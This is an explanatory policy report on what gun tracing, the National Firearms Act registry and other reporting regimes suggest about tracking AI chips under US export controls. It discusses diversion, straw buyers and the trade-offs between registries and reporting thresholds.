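# What gun, precursor chemical and cash reporting rules teach about tracking AI chips

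## What tracking regimes record, and why AI chips are a candidate

A tracking regime is a set of legal duties that lets a government follow dangerous or suspicious goods or money after the first sale. Governments run such regimes for guns, chemicals used to make illegal drugs, and large cash payments. Some regimes keep a list of every owner, while others only require a shop or bank to record certain transactions. Since about 2022, researchers and US policymakers have been asking whether a similar regime could work for AI chips, the high-end processors (also called accelerators) that data centres use to train and run artificial intelligence models.

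### The chips and the export controls

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk distinguished them from the weaker chips in cars and appliances, and from gaming processors, which can be about as powerful but exchange data with other chips more slowly. The speed of this exchange matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. The essay put the price of leading AI chips at $10,000 to $40,000 each, a figure that is now dated. It also reported that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make the chips, and that manufacturers already marked each one with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. These two facts explain much of the interest in tracking AI chips.

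The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, began restricting exports of these chips to China on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the rules a year later, justified the controls on the grounds that the chips help China to modernise its military and extend surveillance, and that AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

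Policy has changed several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent chips. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to send these chips to China, but from January 2026 it judged them case by case, under conditions that included testing by an independent US laboratory. It kept the presumption of refusal for more powerful chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in a single quarter, but was no longer shipping any and had given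 no reason.

An export licence covers one sale to a named buyer. Once BIS has approved the sale and the chips have shipped, what happens next depends on whoever holds them. They may be diverted, which means moved to a forbidden user, use or country after a lawful sale. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, who described the usual route for AI chips. They may pass from the designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the end user, the person or organisation that finally holds and uses them. Each sale is a chance to smuggle them. Most of the chips are also made outside the United States, where US investigators have less reach. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips entered China illegally in 2024 and 2025.

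*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) blames weak enforcement and gaps in coordination between jurisdictions. Sellers cannot close those gaps alone. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling by itself (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). In November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in all five, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

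The current reason to track chips is export enforcement, but some researchers have the more ambitious goal of identifying who could train the most capable AI models. Training these models takes very large numbers of chips, so a regulator who knew who held the chips would know who had enough. Asterisk's essay proposed first listing chip owners, then requiring anyone with a large number of chips to register big training runs in advance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how states could use a similar list to check that others are keeping a treaty. No such treaty exists, and a list good enough to catch smugglers might be far too incomplete to verify one.

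### Four kinds of record

The regimes for guns, chemicals and cash rely on four instruments, alone or in combination.

A registry is a central record of who currently holds each item. A transfer report is a notice to the authorities that an item has changed hands or is about to. A business must file a threshold report for any transaction above a fixed size, without having to judge the customer. It must file a suspicion report when it judges a transaction suspicious.

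These categories overlap in practice. A registry usually depends on transfer reports to stay current, and the one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would require an update with the new owner and location at each sale. US chip rules already include something close to a transfer report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter does not need the new licence for the five added countries if the buyer is a qualifying company with a US headquarters or parent, but must then report the transaction.

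An imaginary batch of 1,000 chips illustrates the differences. In March, a chip designer sells them all to a distributor. In June, the distributor sells 400 to a new cloud company and keeps the other 600 in its warehouse. The cloud company is a straw buyer, a person or company with a clean record that buys on behalf of someone who could not buy directly. In July, it quietly ships its 400 chips to a customer in a forbidden country. Suppose the law sets the threshold for automatic reports at 500 chips.

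| Instrument | March: 1,000 chips sold to the distributor | June: 400 chips sold on to the cloud company | July: 400 chips diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Distributor holds 1,000 | Distributor holds 600, cloud company 400 | No change, so the entry for 400 chips is now false |
| Transfer report | One notice | A second notice | Nothing |
| Threshold report | One report | Nothing, since 400 is below 500 | Nothing |
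| Suspicion report | Nothing, unless the designer has doubts | One report, if the distributor has doubts | Nothing from the cloud company; perhaps one from a shipper or bank, if the law covers them |

None of the instruments reliably catches the diversion in July, because the party that would have to report it is the one committing it. They differ in how far they let an investigator trace a chip afterwards. If customs officers find one of the 400 chips in August, they can trace it to the cloud company through the registry entry for its serial number. Transfer reports also identify the cloud company, provided that they list serial numbers and someone can search them. Threshold reports identify only the distributor, which can truthfully say that it sold the chip in June.

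Only a suspicion report could give officials a reason to look at the cloud company before July. It is also the report most likely to go unfiled, because a distributor that wants the sale may decide not to wonder why a new company needs 400 chips. Requiring notice before the sale would give officials a chance to refuse, but straw buyers are used to pass such checks. If the authorities cut the threshold to 300 chips, the cloud company could buy 200 in June and 200 in July, a trick known as structuring.

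The cloud company could also serve its hidden customer by keeping the chips in its own racks and renting them out over the internet, and every entry in the registry would stay correct. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to this problem in November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop firms from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

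According to Morrison Foerster, the rule has its own threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than this to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200-class chip is rated below 21,000, so 400 of them total less than 8.4 million. The imaginary cloud company would stay under the threshold unless it had other chips serving such customers in the same data centre or in others linked to it.

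### Stocks and flows

A registry describes a stock: who holds what now. The other three instruments describe flows: what moved, when, and between whom. Simple bookkeeping connects the two. For any holder,

chips held now = chips held at the start + chips received − chips passed on − chips scrapped.

For the distributor in the example, that is 0 + 1,000 − 400 − 0 = 600. An inspector who counts 600 at the warehouse has confirmed the books. At the cloud company, the books show 400, but the inspector would find none. Inspectors can therefore find the July diversion without a lucky seizure, but they need both a record of the expected stock and a physical count.

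Several proposals for chips build on this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction to the accounts states keep of nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip and having inspectors audit the registry at random. It argues that inspectors would not need to check every chip because a data centre capable of training a leading model needs so many that a sample would probably reveal diversion. This is plausible if 10,000 chips go missing as a single block, but less so if forty go missing from each of 250 small firms.

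The equation also includes the chips held at the start. Transfer reports that begin next year will not cover chips sold last year unless someone resells them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises this problem for developers who might split a training run across many sites to avoid notice. Splitting wastes computing power, so it takes more chips, which would be hard to hide from a registry covering most of the world's chips. But a developer could supplement registered chips with older unregistered ones and exceed a legal limit without the regulator's knowledge.

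Shipment records can also overstate how many chips are in use in a country. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports to the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a tally of shipments would count these chips as having reached China. Only a record of holdings would distinguish them from chips in use in mainland data centres.

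### Where the comparison came from

The phrase "stock and flow accounting" entered this discussion on 5 October 2022, two days before the first US controls, when Cullen (2022), in *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for precedents. Under the scheme Cullen had in mind, owners would declare in real time who possessed which numbered chips, with penalties for undeclared or unauthorised transfers. Cullen already had five candidates: nuclear material and weapons components, firearms, some financial instruments, cars, and real estate. An ideal precedent would involve a physical object that was economically important and had both civilian and military uses, under a regime that registered current ownership and every transfer and punished failures to do so. Cullen noted that many of the five lacked at least one of these traits.

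In reply, one reader pointed to the controls on chemical weapons and their precursors. Another, replying to the copy of *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows* on LessWrong, a related forum, suggested drug ingredients and "big amounts of cash".

Guns, drug precursors and cash fit Cullen's list unevenly. A gun is a durable object with a serial number, so it is the closest match to a chip. A precursor chemical is a powder or liquid that the buyer uses up, so there is little point in registering its owner for years afterwards, and governments monitor purchases and shipments instead. Nobody registers the owners of banknotes. Chemicals and cash are still worth studying because they show how threshold and suspicion reports perform where a registry is impractical, and a registry of chips may also be impractical.

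### How to judge a regime

Four tests make such different regimes comparable.

Coverage is the share of items and transactions that the reporting rules apply to. The usual gaps are old stock, private resales and foreign sellers.

Some people will get round any rule, so it is useful to know how much money, skill and risk evasion requires. Feldgoise took this view of chip controls in his interview with Tavenner, saying that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the broad aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings.

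Burden means the time, money and sales that reporting rules take from those who must comply, and official figures can badly understate it. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the time for one licence application at 29.7 minutes. That may be a fair estimate for filling in the form, but it can hardly include the work behind it, such as showing that US customers will face no delays or checking who will use the chips remotely. Companies that commented on the 2022 controls complained to BIS that the rules affected tens of millions of separate items, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales for fear of a mistake. Sales lost this way are part of the burden, but no one reports them. BIS denied that only a few specialists could follow the rules, though it did simplify some.

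The last test is how officials use the data. A government can collect millions of records and open very few of them. It matters who can search the records, how quickly, and whether a search has ever led to a refused sale, an arrest or a recovered item. Broader coverage often makes the data harder to use, because a lower reporting threshold captures more transactions but makes the ones worth investigating harder to find among routine records.

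Agencies most readily publish counts of reports filed, sales blocked and goods seized. These counts don't measure prevention. If seizures double, smuggling may have doubled, or customs officers may have searched twice as many crates. A buyer who gives up after hearing about a new registry doesn't appear in its records.

Chip smuggling already presents this problem. Feldgoise told Tavenner that prosecutions and press investigations had exposed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum for the total, and he compared the rest to the hidden part of an iceberg. Suppose the known cases came to 50,000 chips. The true total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggling stays hidden, and 500,000 if nine-tenths does. Better evidence has to come from outside the reporting system, such as from black-market prices or from comparing places that adopted a rule with similar places that did not.

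## Tracing guns through dealers' records in the United States

The US government has no central list of who owns ordinary guns, although it registers machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons. When police want to know where a gun they found came from, they send its details to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF staff then try to trace it from the maker, through the records of each business that handled it, to the first person who bought it in a shop.

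Tracing depends on two duties in the Gun Control Act of 1968. Makers and importers must mark each gun, and every licensed gun business must record what it receives and passes on. When a shop sells a gun to an ordinary customer, it must also complete and keep Form 4473, which identifies the buyer.

### From the serial number to the first buyer

Suppose police in Ohio find a pistol in 2026. A factory made it in 2021, and a shop sold it in 2022. An officer sends the make, model, calibre and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia, usually through a website called eTrace. The centre may trace a gun only for a criminal investigation.

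Staff first check the description. Police initially misidentify about 30% of guns, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023), though the centre can correct most of these. Staff then look for the pistol in data that ATF already holds, such as theft reports and earlier traces. If they find nothing, they contact the maker, which looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the Form 4473. ATF passes the buyer's name to the police.

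Each business has 24 hours to answer a trace request. A successful trace involves 3.5 licensed businesses on average, and the average trace takes 9.3 days, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center (NTC) Trace Request*. In 2025, a trade association told ATF that the growing number of requests was straining dealers' staff, and asked for up to five business days to answer routine ones. ATF replied that the statute set the 24-hour limit, and that delays would add up from one business to the next. Many large makers and wholesalers comply with less work by letting the centre query their electronic sales records directly. The centre can search only by serial number, and the data stays with the company, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center* fact sheet.

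Urgent traces can be much faster. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, a trace of the gun he left behind identified him as its buyer, and police arrested him within hours, according to ATF (2026).

The centre conducted 614,995 traces in fiscal 2024 and identified a purchaser in 464,325 of them, about 75%, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposed rule on how long dealers and ATF should keep records. For guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2021, the median time from last known sale to recovery was 1,293 days, about three and a half years.

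ATF also publishes a higher completion rate, 84% for 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once it has confirmed the maker or importer. Of the 2021 requests, 8.5% failed because the description was invalid or incomplete and 3.2% because the gun predated the 1968 law. In its 2026 fact sheet, ATF claims that roughly 75% of traces give police a lead they can use to solve crimes, but it does not say how many led to an arrest. That 75% is almost exactly the share of traces that produce a name, so ATF appears to be counting every name as a useful lead.

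### Why ATF has to ask the dealers

Congress has forbidden ATF to keep records of every sale in one database, where it could look up the Ohio pistol's first buyer immediately. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 bans "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions" (now 18 U.S.C. 926(a)). Congress had already barred ATF in 1979 from spending money to centralise dealers' records, and it made that restriction permanent in fiscal 2012.

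Dealers are supposed to keep their own records, but one who closes without a successor must send them to ATF within 30 days, and ATF scans them. By June 2025 its tracing centre held about 1.3 billion images and was receiving some 6.8 million more records a month. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* reports that the centre used this government archive of closed dealers' records to complete 46% of the trace requests it received in 2022 and 2023.

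ATF staff cannot search this archive by name, because a permanent spending restriction forbids them to retrieve the records electronically by name or personal identification code, and the images have no searchable text. *Congress Banned a Gun Registry; AI Inference May Render the Prohibition Obsolete* (Schlangen, 2026) quotes a 2024 interview in which Steven Dettelbach, then ATF's director, said that the agency paid to have the search function removed from its Adobe software. The lack of search also makes the archive slower to use for its lawful purpose. At the end of 2021, ATF had a backlog of 47 million pages.

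### Where the trail goes cold

Suppose the buyer of the Ohio pistol sold it to a neighbour in 2024. ATF's *Reporting Multiple Firearms Sales or Other Dispositions* explains that federal law requires no record of a sale between two people without gun licences. The trace would still count as a success because it would reach the first buyer, but police would then have to find that person and ask where the pistol went.

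Among guns that ATF traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023, the person found with the gun was the purchaser in only 13% of cases and someone else in 56%. In the remaining 31%, police had not linked the gun to anyone. Excluding those, the purchaser still had the gun in about 19% of cases. The other purchasers may have sold the gun, given it away, had it stolen or bought it for someone else, and investigators cannot tell from the trace which of these happened.

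A gun can also return to a shop. If the neighbour sold the pistol to a pawnshop and the pawnshop sold it again, the pawnshop would have a new Form 4473 naming the latest buyer. But the records ATF follows from the factory lead to the first shop, so it would have no reason to call the pawnshop.

From 2000, ATF partly closed this gap with Demand Letter 2, a programme through which it also monitored dealers with many traced guns more closely. A dealer received the letter if ATF had traced at least 25 guns (ten until 2018) to the shop in a calendar year, each within three years of its sale. The dealer had to send ATF the make, model, serial number and acquisition date of the used guns that came into the shop, but not customers' names. Dealers reported 10.6 million used guns between 2000 and 2021, and ATF traced 190,598 of them. In 2021 alone, the data helped complete 17,396 traces, according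 to Smoking Gun's *ATF Stops Monitoring Dealers Who Sell the Most Crime Guns*, an article on a gun control website.

ATF has since ended the programme. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, announced the decision in June 2025 in a statement carried by The Outdoor Wire (2025). NSSF objected that campaigners had used the list of dealers to "name-and-shame" shops for crimes they had no part in. Its factsheet (NSSF, 2024) quotes ATF's warning that a trace does not in itself suggest wrongdoing by the dealer or the first buyer.

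This objection has some merit, since the threshold did not adjust for how many guns a shop sold. But Brady, a gun control group, found that some of the country's largest retailers had stayed off the list, which it credited to their precautions against suspicious sales. Brady is now suing ATF for records about the programme, as Michigan Public's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* (2026) reported in June.

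Straw buying is harder to fix with better records, because the paperwork can be complete and still name the wrong person. A trace will find the straw buyer, but only after police recover a gun. In a case ATF describes from Atlanta in 2023, a dealer noticed young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk and alerted the authorities. Agents traced about 116 guns, which led them to other dealers and straw buyers, and then to a group smuggling guns to Mexican cartels. Prosecutors charged nine people, including a man who ran the operation from a Georgia prison.

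The Atlanta investigation began when a dealer became suspicious, and tracing then showed how far the scheme extended. Congress created new federal trafficking crimes in 2022 but provided no money to enforce them, as ATF complained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren. The administration asked for $73.4 million for this and related work, partly to hire 100 more agents.

Home-made guns may have no dealer record. Police recovered and submitted 92,702 for tracing between 2017 and 2023, or 4% of traced crime guns, according to the gun control group Everytown (2026). The share was higher in Mexico, where they made up 9% of the guns that the authorities submitted to ATF in 2022 and 2023.

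### Reports that arrive before the crime

A trace starts with a recovered gun, usually years after the sale. Dealers also have to send ATF some reports much sooner.

The main reporting rule requires a dealer who sells two or more handguns to the same person within five consecutive business days to report the sales by the end of the day, with a copy to local law enforcement. Buyers can easily stay below this threshold by buying one pistol a week, or one from each of two shops on the same day.

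If police later recover one of the reported guns, ATF can identify the buyer without calling every business in the chain. ATF deletes buyers' names after two years unless a trace has linked the record to a criminal investigation.

Dealers reported 669,111 multiple sales in 2021, covering 1.54 million handguns. Among the guns police recovered that year, ATF traced 36,476 that had been bought in multiple sales, about one for every 42 handguns reported. These made up 10% of all the guns that ATF traced to a purchaser. But bulk purchases are common among ordinary buyers too. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026) cites an ATF estimate of 38.4 million guns sold in 2020 and 2021 together, so the handguns in reported multiple sales were about 8% of an average year's total.

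This comparison is rough because shops had sold the recovered guns over many years. Still, it suggests that a multiple sale alone is a weak sign of trafficking. The reports would be more useful combined with other evidence, such as a buyer whose earlier purchases have turned up at crime scenes.

### The border-state rifle rule

The handgun rule left out rifles, which Mexican cartels want. Data from tracing guns recovered in Mexico prompted ATF to act, according to the appeals court ruling in *10 Ring Precision v. Jones*. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 27% of the guns recovered in Mexico and traced between fiscal 2004 and 2008 were long guns. About 70% of traced guns came from Texas, California and Arizona.

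In August 2011 ATF began requiring dealers and pawnbrokers in those three states and New Mexico to report multiple sales of certain semi-automatic rifles. The NRA (2011), the main gun owners' lobby, warned that traffickers would switch to smaller purchases. It said dealers were already volunteering hundreds of leads, which ATF might lose if suspicious buyers stopped buying in bulk.

A good evaluation would compare trafficking from these four states with trafficking from similar states, before and after 2011. No such study seems to exist. Outside researchers would struggle to do one, because Congress has allowed only law enforcement to see detailed trace data since 2003.

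The nearest substitute is ATF's *Firearm Commerce, Crime Guns, and the Southwest Border*, which describes guns that Mexican authorities submitted in 2022 and 2023. The median time from sale to recovery was 2.1 years for guns from multiple sales and 6.0 years for other guns. ATF treats a short interval as a sign of trafficking, so the difference supports paying attention to multiple sales. But part of the difference may be an artefact of the reporting rules. Nobody had to report a bulk purchase of rifles in 2005, so those rifles could not appear in the multiple-sale group, which therefore lacks many of the oldest rifles.

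The figures also show no drop in trafficking that could be credited to the rule. Rifles and shotguns made up 38% of the guns that Mexico submitted for tracing in 2022 and 2023, compared with the 27% that GAO reported for long guns before the rule. Texas, California and Arizona supplied 73% of the submitted guns that ATF traced to a purchaser, about the same share as before the rule. Trafficking might have been worse without the rule, and Mexican authorities may have changed which guns they submit.

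ATF thinks that dealers were probably switching licences to avoid filing the reports. The rule covered businesses with a dealer's or pawnbroker's licence, but a manufacturer's licence also allows retail sales. Manufacturers' share of estimated sales in the four states rose from 12.9% in 2017 to 20.1% in 2023.

This is plausible, since manufacturers had a much smaller share elsewhere (13.4% in 2022 and 2023). But the number of licensed manufacturers grew by 54% nationwide between 2017 and 2023, so some dealers must have had other reasons. ATF extended the rule to manufacturers and importers in October 2024, 13 years after it began.

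### Missing stock and short intervals

Dealers must report a stolen or missing gun within 48 hours of discovering the loss. They reported 10,383 such guns in 2025, according to ATF's *Federal Firearms Licensee Theft/Loss Report*. Thieves took about 3,200 of them. The other 7,220 were guns that dealers had recorded but could not account for when checking their inventory. Some of these may be clerical errors, and others may have been sold without a record.

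Dealers have 48 hours to report a theft after they notice it, so a dealer who rarely counts stock can comply with the rule and still report a theft a year after it happened. Ten dealers accounted for 2,093 of the missing or stolen guns, about a fifth of the total.

ATF also finds warning signs itself in completed traces. It treats a gun that police recover within three years of its sale as possible evidence of trafficking. If many such guns trace back to one buyer or shop, agents have a reason to look more closely.

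This measure also changes with gun sales. The median interval fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 years in 2021, then rose to 2.9 years in 2023. Everytown attributes much of the increase in short intervals around 2021 to the surge in gun sales during 2020 and 2021, since when people own more new guns, more of the guns found at crime scenes will be new. Similarly, a shop that doubles its sales will tend to have more short-interval traces, even if its customers are no more dangerous than before.

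### One inspection in nine years

Traces and alerts are only as reliable as dealers' records, which ATF checks through inspections. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* lists 127,739 licensees, including 49,984 collectors, which leaves 77,755 businesses. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections that year. At that rate, a business could expect an inspection about once every nine years.

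Inspectors found no violations in 54% of cases. In the rest, they often found errors that can make a trace fail, including 40,763 failures to keep accurate, complete or timely records of guns received and passed on. They also found 6,608 failures to report multiple handgun sales. In fiscal 2022, they had found 4,407 such reporting failures in 6,979 inspections, according to Everytown's *Damming the Iron River*. The number per inspection rose by about a quarter, though inspectors may have chosen different kinds of shop in the two years.

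In fiscal 2025, only 83 inspections ended with a recommendation to revoke the dealer's licence. Another 881 ended with the dealer surrendering the licence or going out of business.

The Trump administration has relaxed enforcement. In 2025 ATF ended the Biden administration's stricter policy on revoking licences and invited dealers who had lost their licences under that policy to reapply. ATF says its new policy focuses more on whether guns can be traced and less on immaterial paperwork errors. In principle this could direct inspectors towards the records that matter most. But ProPublica reported that the administration had also moved hundreds of ATF agents to immigration work and scaled back prosecutions for gun trafficking.

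### Twenty years, thirty years or for ever

Between 1985 and 2022, dealers could destroy their sales records after 20 years. ATF then required them to keep the records for as long as they stayed in business. Its May 2026 proposal would bring back a limit of either 20 or 30 years from the sale. It would also require ATF, for the first time, to destroy closed dealers' records within 20 or 30 years of receiving them. Makers and importers would still have to keep permanent records of the guns they produced or imported.

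ATF argues that the tracing benefit of storing records indefinitely, on paper or electronically, no longer justifies the burden on dealers. In fiscal 2015, 25% of the traces that identified a purchaser needed records more than 20 years old. By fiscal 2024, this had fallen to 11%.

But ATF put no dollar figure on the savings, calling them "of unknown magnitude". They are probably small for now. Only 17% of licensees have held a licence for 20 years, so most have no records old enough to throw away. Everytown replies that these long-established businesses may include many of the biggest sellers, whose records would be especially useful.

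Everytown's main objection is that the share of traces relying on old records has fallen, but the number has changed little. Old records helped to complete 55,036 traces in fiscal 2015 and 49,920 in fiscal 2024. ATF uses the 2024 figure as the number of traces that would fail each year under a 20-year limit, compared with 29,377 under a 30-year limit. In one passage ATF says the longer limit would save almost 10,000 traces, but its table shows a difference of 20,543.

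The immediate loss could be smaller than ATF estimates. Nearly all traces that use old records seem to rely on closed dealers' files, and the retention period for those files would start when ATF received them. If a shop sold a gun in 2000 and closed in 2015, ATF could keep the record until 2035 under the 20-year option.

Everytown's estimate of more than 67,000 affected guns a year is too high. Everytown took the share of old guns among those that ATF traced to a purchaser and applied it to all trace requests, including the many that did not identify a purchaser.

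Experience under the old limit is less alarming, but a poor guide to what the new proposal would do. Between 2010 and 2021, 16,324 traces failed because dealers had destroyed the records, or about 1,360 a year. Of these, 1,013 were in cases of homicide or attempted homicide. The number stayed low partly because ATF kept all the records that closed dealers sent in, and the new proposal would end that practice too.

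The privacy argument is mostly about this archive. ATF estimates that 500 million of the archive's images are more than 20 years old, and it says that reducing the volume would ease fears that it has built or will build a registry. Everytown calls these fears baseless because a registry is already illegal. ATF says that GAO examined the archive in 2016 and found that it complied with the registry prohibitions. The title of GAO's report, however, says that ATF "did not always comply" with the spending restriction.

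Schlangen thinks the images are dangerous because they contain all the names and serial numbers, and the ability to search them is "a configuration setting away". He also argues that AI could combine the images with other federal data to infer who owns which guns, without anyone building a formal registry. He does not claim that the government is doing this.

Destroying the records would prevent searches even if a later government lifted a ban on searching them. Everytown objects to the proposal for this reason, since no future rule could bring the records back for tracing. It suggests that dealers could instead send their oldest files to ATF for scanning. That would save dealers the cost of storage but enlarge the archive that worries gun owners.

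## Approval before every transfer under the US National Firearms Act

A dealer's record shows a gun's first buyer but misses most private resales. The National Firearms Act of 1934 covered those resales for machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a few other weapons. It set up a central registry that listed the holder of each one. Nobody could lawfully transfer one, whether by sale, gift or bequest, until the government had approved it.

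The system is no longer compulsory for most of these weapons. On 9 October 2026, after a court ruling, ATF stopped enforcing registration and approval for everything except machine guns and "destructive devices", such as bombs and weapons with a very large bore.

### From the factory to the customer

A factory that made a silencer in 2025 had to file a Form 2 by the end of the next business day, which put the silencer on the registry. To sell it to a shop, the factory filed a Form 3 and waited for ATF's approval. When a customer chose the silencer, ATF received a Form 4 with the customer's fingerprints, a passport-style photo and a $200 tax payment, and the local police chief received notice. The silencer stayed in the shop while ATF ran a background check.

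Once ATF approved the form, the customer became the registered holder and could take the silencer home. Owners must keep the approved form and show it to ATF on request. If the customer later sold the silencer to a neighbour, that sale needed its own Form 4 and another $200.

People who wanted to build a weapon covered by the Act themselves had to get approval first, as ATF explains in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). Owners of short-barrelled rifles also needed permission to take them across a state line.

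Waiting times have varied widely, as the table of average waits in days shows. The 2004 and 2006 figures come from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms Registration* (2007), and the recent ones come from ATF's *Current Processing Times* (2026).

| Application | 2004 | 2006 | October 2026, online | October 2026, paper |
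|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1, to make a weapon | 99 | 28 | 5 | 14 |
| Form 3, transfer between licensed businesses | 30 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Form 4, transfer to an individual | 81 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| Form 5, other tax-exempt transfers | 30 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The head of ATF's registration branch credited the improvement by 2006 to contractors who typed in the paper forms, which freed other staff to review them. The improvement didn't last, and a writer for the gun website GunsAmerica waited about ten months for a transfer in 2018 but only three days in March 2026, according to the site's *Silencer Form 4s Exploded After the Tax Hit $0*. So the long waits were mostly due to staffing and software, and were not an unavoidable result of requiring approval.

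One weakness of requiring approval rather than notice is that lawful trade stops when the office closes. During the government shutdown of October 2025, ATF sent its examiners home and put all private applications on hold. After 17 days, it agreed to recall them, according to Gun Owners of America's *ATF Recalls NFA Examiners to Work During Shutdown* (2025).

In April 2026 ATF proposed to stop notifying police chiefs, citing legal challenges and a limited effect on public safety. It also proposed to let married couples register weapons jointly. The law firm Wiley Rein describes both proposals in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026). ATF estimated that dropping the police notices would save $11.4 million a year, according to Rifle Configurator (2026).

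### What happened when the tax went

In fiscal 2025 ATF received 1,445,407 applications. It processed forms covering 5,817,780 weapons, but that figure counts movements rather than new weapons, so a silencer that went from factory to shop to customer in the same year would appear three times.

Congress intended the $200 tax to be a burden. It set the tax in 1934 at the average price of a machine gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025), and then left it unchanged as inflation reduced its value. In July 2025 Senator Chris Murphy proposed raising it to $4,709, roughly what $200 in 1934 would be worth now, in an amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025). Congress had just abolished the tax, from 1 January 2026, on everything except machine guns and destructive devices. ATF expected this to cost the government $2.4 billion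 over ten years, according to GAO.

American Rifleman's *150,000 NFA Applications Filed On Day 1 After $0 Tax Stamp* (2026) reported that buyers filed about 150,000 forms on the first day without the $200 tax, compared with around 2,500 on a usual day, and that ATF's website struggled. GunsAmerica obtained monthly figures for silencer transfers on Form 4. Applications averaged 60,972 a month in 2025, jumped to 240,321 in January 2026 and fell to 147,313 in February. Some of the January applicants had waited for the tax to end. But applications in May were still about twice the 2025 average, at 121,117, according to The Firearm Blog's *Silencer Saturday #442*. The tax had evidently deterred many people who were willing to submit fingerprints.

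ATF kept up with applications. In May it processed slightly more applications of all kinds than it received. Between January and early November it received 1,364,822 applications to transfer silencers and processed 1,350,686, a shortfall of about 14,000.

### A registry that depended on a tax

On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in Texas, James Wesley Hendrix, ruled in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* that the registration rules for silencers and short-barrelled guns were unconstitutional, because Congress had created them under its power to tax and had since cut the tax on those weapons to zero. *Brown v. ATF Amicus Missouri* (2026), a brief in a similar case, argues that Congress's power over interstate commerce would support the rules anyway. Hendrix had rejected that argument because Congress had not relied on this power in 1934.

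His ruling protected only the people, businesses and states that had sued, along with the groups' members and the businesses' customers. Diaz (2026), in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, called the result a confusing patchwork. The Justice Department did not appeal. Sources quoted in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) said President Trump had ordered it not to. In October, ATF extended the ruling's benefit to everyone.

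Shops must still run a background check on a silencer buyer and keep a Form 4473, so ATF can trace a new silencer to its first buyer, as it can with an ordinary gun. In about 15 states, state law still requires buyers to go through the federal process, according to *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Richer, 2026). Elsewhere, private resales can again go unrecorded. In some states they also need no background check, according to *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”* (Lickenbrock, 2026).

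ATF still accepts voluntary registrations, and owners have a reason to file them. The law has not changed, and ATF warns that enforcement could resume if Congress restored the tax or a higher court overturned the ruling. Unregistered silencers would then be contraband, and owners would generally have no right to register them late. The Attorney General could declare an amnesty of up to 90 days but would not have to. *NO APPEAL. THE RULING STANDS* (2026), from the silencer maker SilencerCo, reproduces these warnings and lists 27 states where customers can now skip the federal form.

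Before the change, a missing entry showed investigators that someone had broken the law, but now it may mean only that the owner bought the silencer after 9 October.

### When the registry is wrong

A mistake in this registry could send an owner to prison, whereas a mistake in a dealer's records may leave police without a lead. Possessing an unregistered weapon is a felony, and the government can seize the weapon. The owner cannot correct the omission by registering the weapon again. Congress allowed a 30-day amnesty in 1968, and since then only makers, manufacturers and importers have been able to add weapons, apart from government agencies registering ones they have seized.

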